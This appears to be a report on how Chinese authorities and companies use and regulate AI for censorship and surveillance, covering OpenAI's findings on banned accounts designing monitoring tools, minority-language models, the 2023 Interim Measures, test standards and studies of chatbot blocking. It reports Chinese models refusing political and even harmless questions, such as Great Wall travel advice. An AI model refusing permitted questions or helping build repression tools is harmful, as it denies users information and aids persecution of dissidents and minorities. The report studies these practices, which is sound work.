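At least one Chinese developer has used an American model for this kind of work. OpenAI's case study *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned and that probably originated in China. The users had asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches for social media monitoring tools and to edit and debug the code, but the tools themselves ran on other companies' models. Nover's *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool* identifies the model as Llama, which the American company Meta lets anyone download, and describes a tool for collecting anti-Chinese posts in real time. Yang and Roberts (2023) had warned of a similar problem in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, in which data from democracies improves AI that autocracies use for repression.

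OpenAI found more such users later that year. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts that appeared to be linked to Chinese government entities. Some of the users asked for proposals for large-scale systems to monitor social media conversations. The Washington Times (2025) reports that one user wanted a design for a "probe" that could scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and TikTok for what the user said was a government client. ChatGPT helped with designs and promotional material but did not do any monitoring.

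These cases are independent of the leaked dataset, and OpenAI could see the requests directly. They show that people in China were developing AI monitoring tools and looking for official customers. OpenAI could not directly observe a tool that ran on Llama, so its reports can't establish how well the tools worked or whether anyone bought them. The reports also provide little evidence about deletion, because Chinese regulators have no direct power to remove posts from Facebook or X. An official who found a hostile post there would be more likely to report it or put pressure on its author.

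OpenAI's 2026 reports contain less about how platforms screen posts with AI. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) covers covert propaganda by a user with links to Chinese law enforcement. The *June 2026 Threat Report* lists surveillance and censorship as dangers, but its Chinese case is a campaign against data centres in the United States.

### Minority languages

Foreign models help less with Uyghur or Tibetan because there is far less text in these languages to train on. Uyghurs in China number about 12 million, Tibetans and Mongolians about 6 million each, and ethnic Koreans 1.7 million. Some members of these minorities do not read or speak their group's language, and companies have little commercial reason to build models for so few users. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models handle these languages poorly. *Do Chinese models speak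 Chinese languages?* (2025) also found that Chinese models sometimes could not identify Kazakh or Uyghur. Platforms therefore still need people to check Tibetan posts, and some of the job advertisements ask for reviewers who know Tibetan and Uyghur.

The state is paying to close the gap. In 2023 the Ministry of Education established a laboratory at Minzu University of China in Beijing to develop LLMs in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. One of its aims is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would follow topics, measure sentiment and issue early warnings. The laboratory also wants to apply these methods to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's foreign infrastructure programme, some of which have speakers of the same languages. In June 2025 the authorities in Lhasa, Tibet, announced a project to promote Tibetan LLMs, partly for "long-term stability". Tibetan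 Review's *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (2025) reports that a Tibetan model was launched in November 2025, before it had completed registration with regulators.

The laboratory's description of its research makes the purpose clear, but it does not show that a working system exists. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, an essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) examine what AI can do to enforce a law that took effect in the summer of 2026 and requires, among other things, the deletion and reporting of content that undermines ethnic unity. They judge AI to be worse at policing such content than many people assume. The models they tested still wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian, and they found that the state's progress on minority languages was not reaching commercial models.

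The tests measured whether chatbots refuse requests, not whether they can recognise forbidden posts. A model that can write hate speech in Kazakh might well identify the same text as hateful if an operator asked it to. The tests do show that developers had not extended their safeguards to these languages. The models that the state is funding for monitoring could perform better or worse than the commercial ones, and testing them would require Kazakh or Uyghur posts labelled by people who understand those languages.

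## What the 2023 rules require and how chatbots comply

The CAC and six other government bodies issued China's rules for chatbots in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. They start with the training data and require a review before release, because a chatbot can produce forbidden text itself, without a user posting it.

### The Interim Measures

Article 4 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* requires generative AI to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve values officially listed by the Communist Party. The article also forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also prohibits terrorist content, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and harmful false information. Most of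 these rules repeat earlier content laws, but they now apply to text that a company's own program produces.

Providers must use training data from lawful sources. If they find that their service has produced illegal content, they must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report the matter to the authorities. The retraining requirement is unusual because deleting a post from a platform does not involve changing a model.

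Article 17 covers services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice include public chatbots. Their providers must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC before release. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* cites CAC figures showing that 238 services completed this filing in 2024. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a study from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, puts the total at 611 services and 306 apps by November 2025. Regulators reportedly closed two websites in July 2023, before the Measures took effect, for offering generative AI without meeting legal requirements.

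Article 2 limits the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. Three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun explain that the drafters made this exemption explicit after public comments on the April 2023 draft, and they read it as covering both research and a company's internal use (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023, *平衡与发展*).

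A model that Weibo runs to flag users' posts appears to fall outside the Interim Measures because it produces labels for Weibo's own staff and software. A moderation tool that Baidu sells to other platforms is a harder case, because the Measures also cover services provided through programming interfaces, and an interface open to any buyer might count as public. The duty to remove users' posts comes from the older content laws, which let companies choose the method. The Measures do not require either company to censor its users with an LLM.

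### Turning values into test scores

The core socialist values include democracy and freedom as well as patriotism and harmony, so a developer can't tell from the list alone which answers are acceptable. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, is much more specific. It has been in force since 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

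The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first eight are violations of the core socialist values, from inciting subversion to spreading pornography. Nine risks concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as breach of copyright, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in fields with higher safety requirements, such as medicine.

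A developer has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and update them every month. Testers then draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must contain none of the risks. This threshold applies to the model's output before any other software processes it, so a company can't pass by adding a strict filter to a badly trained model.

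A separate test measures refusals. It requires a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, with at least 300 sampled from each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the sampled questions from the first bank and no more than 5 percent from the second, so a model that refuses everything would fail.

The permitted questions have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model that avoids all of these fails the test. Since the answers must also be free of the 31 risks, the standard favors models that can answer political questions acceptably.

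The standard is a recommendation, and its two refusal limits appear in an appendix marked "for reference", but companies use it to prepare their applications. Developers run the tests themselves, and the authorities also test each model before its release, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an article by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk about the 2024 draft. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, says provincial offices of the CAC often ask for higher scores than those in the standard. It advises clients to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent, or 485 out of 500.

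Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argues that companies can use forbidden training data and conceal it from regulators. The tests also consist of single questions and answers. They don't require anyone to try to talk the model into giving a forbidden answer, so a high score is weak evidence of how it would respond to a persistent user.

### Training the model and filtering around it

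Companies comply in two ways, and most use both. One is to change the model. Developers remove forbidden material from the training text. The standard rules out any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people must check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96 percent of those must be acceptable. Developers then train the model further on examples of approved answers and refusals.

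Training only makes a forbidden answer less likely. A large model's training text is too vast to clean completely, and Ablove and colleagues point out that a model can make up objectionable statements in response to a harmless question. A company that faces penalties for a single bad answer has good reason to want a second safeguard.

That safeguard is a filter outside the model, such as a keyword list or a classifier. The standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords that the company updates at least once a week.

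The standard directs services to check what users type and to suspend service to those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. The rules for chatbots therefore lead companies to monitor users' private questions as well as their public posts.

Whether a company censors a model through a filter or through training matters most outside China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) notes that a filter affects only the company's own service, whereas a restriction learned in training remains in every downloaded copy of the model.

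### Where chatbots block

In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues tested the filters on Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen with 80 sensitive questions. They put each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran all 240 versions five times on each service. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and each company's server, so they could see text that the service had sent and then hidden.

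A service can reject a question immediately, before the model starts to answer. It can stop during the web search, before or after sending the search results to the user's browser. It can also let the model begin an answer and then replace the text with an error message. When the researchers asked Qwen who the leader of China was, the server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate content.

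| Service | Versions blocked at least once (of 240) | Most common stage of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) | Answer |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) | Answer |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | Answer |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | Question |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | Question |

The study counted only blocking by filters outside the model, so Doubao's low figure doesn't show that it is the least censored of the five. If Doubao's model had learned to avoid a subject or recite the official position, the study would have counted its answer as unblocked.

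When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao rejected a question, it did so in all five runs. All four rejected questions in both forms of Chinese about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and about the meaning of "May 35th", a coded name for 4 June. The services blocked answers much less consistently. A service blocked an answer at least once in 349 cases, but in all five runs in only 29 of them.

This is probably because the filter on questions checks the same text every time, while the model words its answer differently in each run, so a name that triggers the filter on answers may appear in some runs but not others. DeepSeek consistently blocked its answers about China's leader, presumably because it is hard to answer that question without writing "Xi Jinping".

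Ablove and colleagues conclude that the services show "a persistent reliance on traditional, dated blocking strategies". The services block the same questions every time, which fits a keyword list, although a classifier with a fixed cut-off would do the same. The finding suggests that advanced AI is only part of how Chinese chatbots censor themselves. In many cases the model produces the forbidden answer, and a simpler program then removes it.

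The researchers found similar blocking when they connected from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. They don't report tests from mainland China, where companies may offer different versions. The services have also changed considerably since March 2025, so the percentages describe them as they were that month.

Ryan and colleagues ran a similar test with politically sensitive images. They found that Chinese models censor images as well as text, and that the restrictions operate at more than one layer.

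### Comparing Chinese and foreign models

Pan and Xu, of Stanford and Princeton, tested whether Chinese models withhold more political information than foreign ones. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, in most cases 100 times each. The questions were drawn from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked.

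When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

The gap in accuracy was smaller. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. The rate of such answers ranged from about 8 to 22 percent for the Chinese models and from 6 to 10 percent for the American ones. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. This might be censorship or a hallucination by a weak model. Weakness is less likely to explain DeepSeek's errors, because it was the newest and most capable of the four Chinese models and had the highest error rate.

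Training on censored Chinese text might also explain why Chinese models refuse more often. To test this, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. If the training text were the whole explanation, refusals should be far more common in Chinese than in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

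This test doesn't rule out an effect of training data, since a model can carry over what it learned in one language to another. The American results are perhaps more telling, because GPT-4o also learned from Chinese text yet refused none of the questions in Chinese. Training on censored text may leave a model ignorant or biased, but doesn't seem to be enough to make it refuse. In separate evidence of bias, Waight (2026) found media scripted by the Chinese state in LLM training data, and found that models describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom.

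Pan and Xu also looked at 30 less sensitive questions among the 145, on subjects such as regulations and historical events that Chinese people can discuss openly. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these. If the Chinese models were simply less capable, or if their developers had made them more cautious in general, the gap should have stayed about the same.

The rules are therefore the most plausible main cause, though Pan and Xu say they haven't proved it. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. But it came out of academic research, which might equally explain why it was less restricted. Pan and Xu used programming interfaces to query the models, so their figures may not reflect filters that users of the apps encounter.

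Chatbots also refuse some harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

### Enforcement and tests since 2025

The CAC has continued to press companies on training and filtering. Pan and Xu quote its account of a 2025 campaign in which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 improved its software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that Doubao, Qwen, Ernie Bot and Tencent's Yuanbao have since tightened their review of training data and output, and that the authorities removed 5.61 million items in the latest campaign. That figure does not measure political censorship, because the campaign's stated targets were false information, impersonation, violent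 or vulgar content and harm to minors.

Since September 2025, new rules alongside the Interim Measures have required AI-generated content to carry a visible or embedded label. In December 2025, the CAC published draft rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality and form emotional ties with users, and took comments until 25 January 2026 (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025).

In recent tests, Chinese models still answer political questions differently from foreign ones. On 28 September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 questions on sensitive subjects, including Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xinjiang. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech article about the test, six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers to 17 to 41 percent of the questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused to answer about two thirds.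 Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers to 70 percent and Mistral Small to 92 percent.

Aleph Alpha has a commercial interest in this result because it sells AI to governments and companies that want an alternative to foreign suppliers. The score also depends on what counts as "balanced", and Claude fell short of it on nearly a third of the questions. Still, the gap is large, and it includes a kind of censorship that refusal rates don't measure. Qwen 3.6, for example, ended its answer to a question about censorship in the United States by defending China's management of the internet. CEIAS had earlier found official Chinese positions in answers about other countries.

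*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports more mixed results from a test for the evaluation company Vals AI. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. This single answer shows that a current Chinese model can criticise the government directly, but not how often this happens. The Interim Measures don't apply to services offered only abroad, which may allow some developers to release less restricted versions there.

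Liu and colleagues gave ten models the same political requests, changing only the setting. The Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. They also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, even if the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on deleted posts in China had found the same concern with collective action. The gap between China and other settings also appeared in models that anyone can download, which suggests that training causes at least part of it, although Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of training from those of filters.
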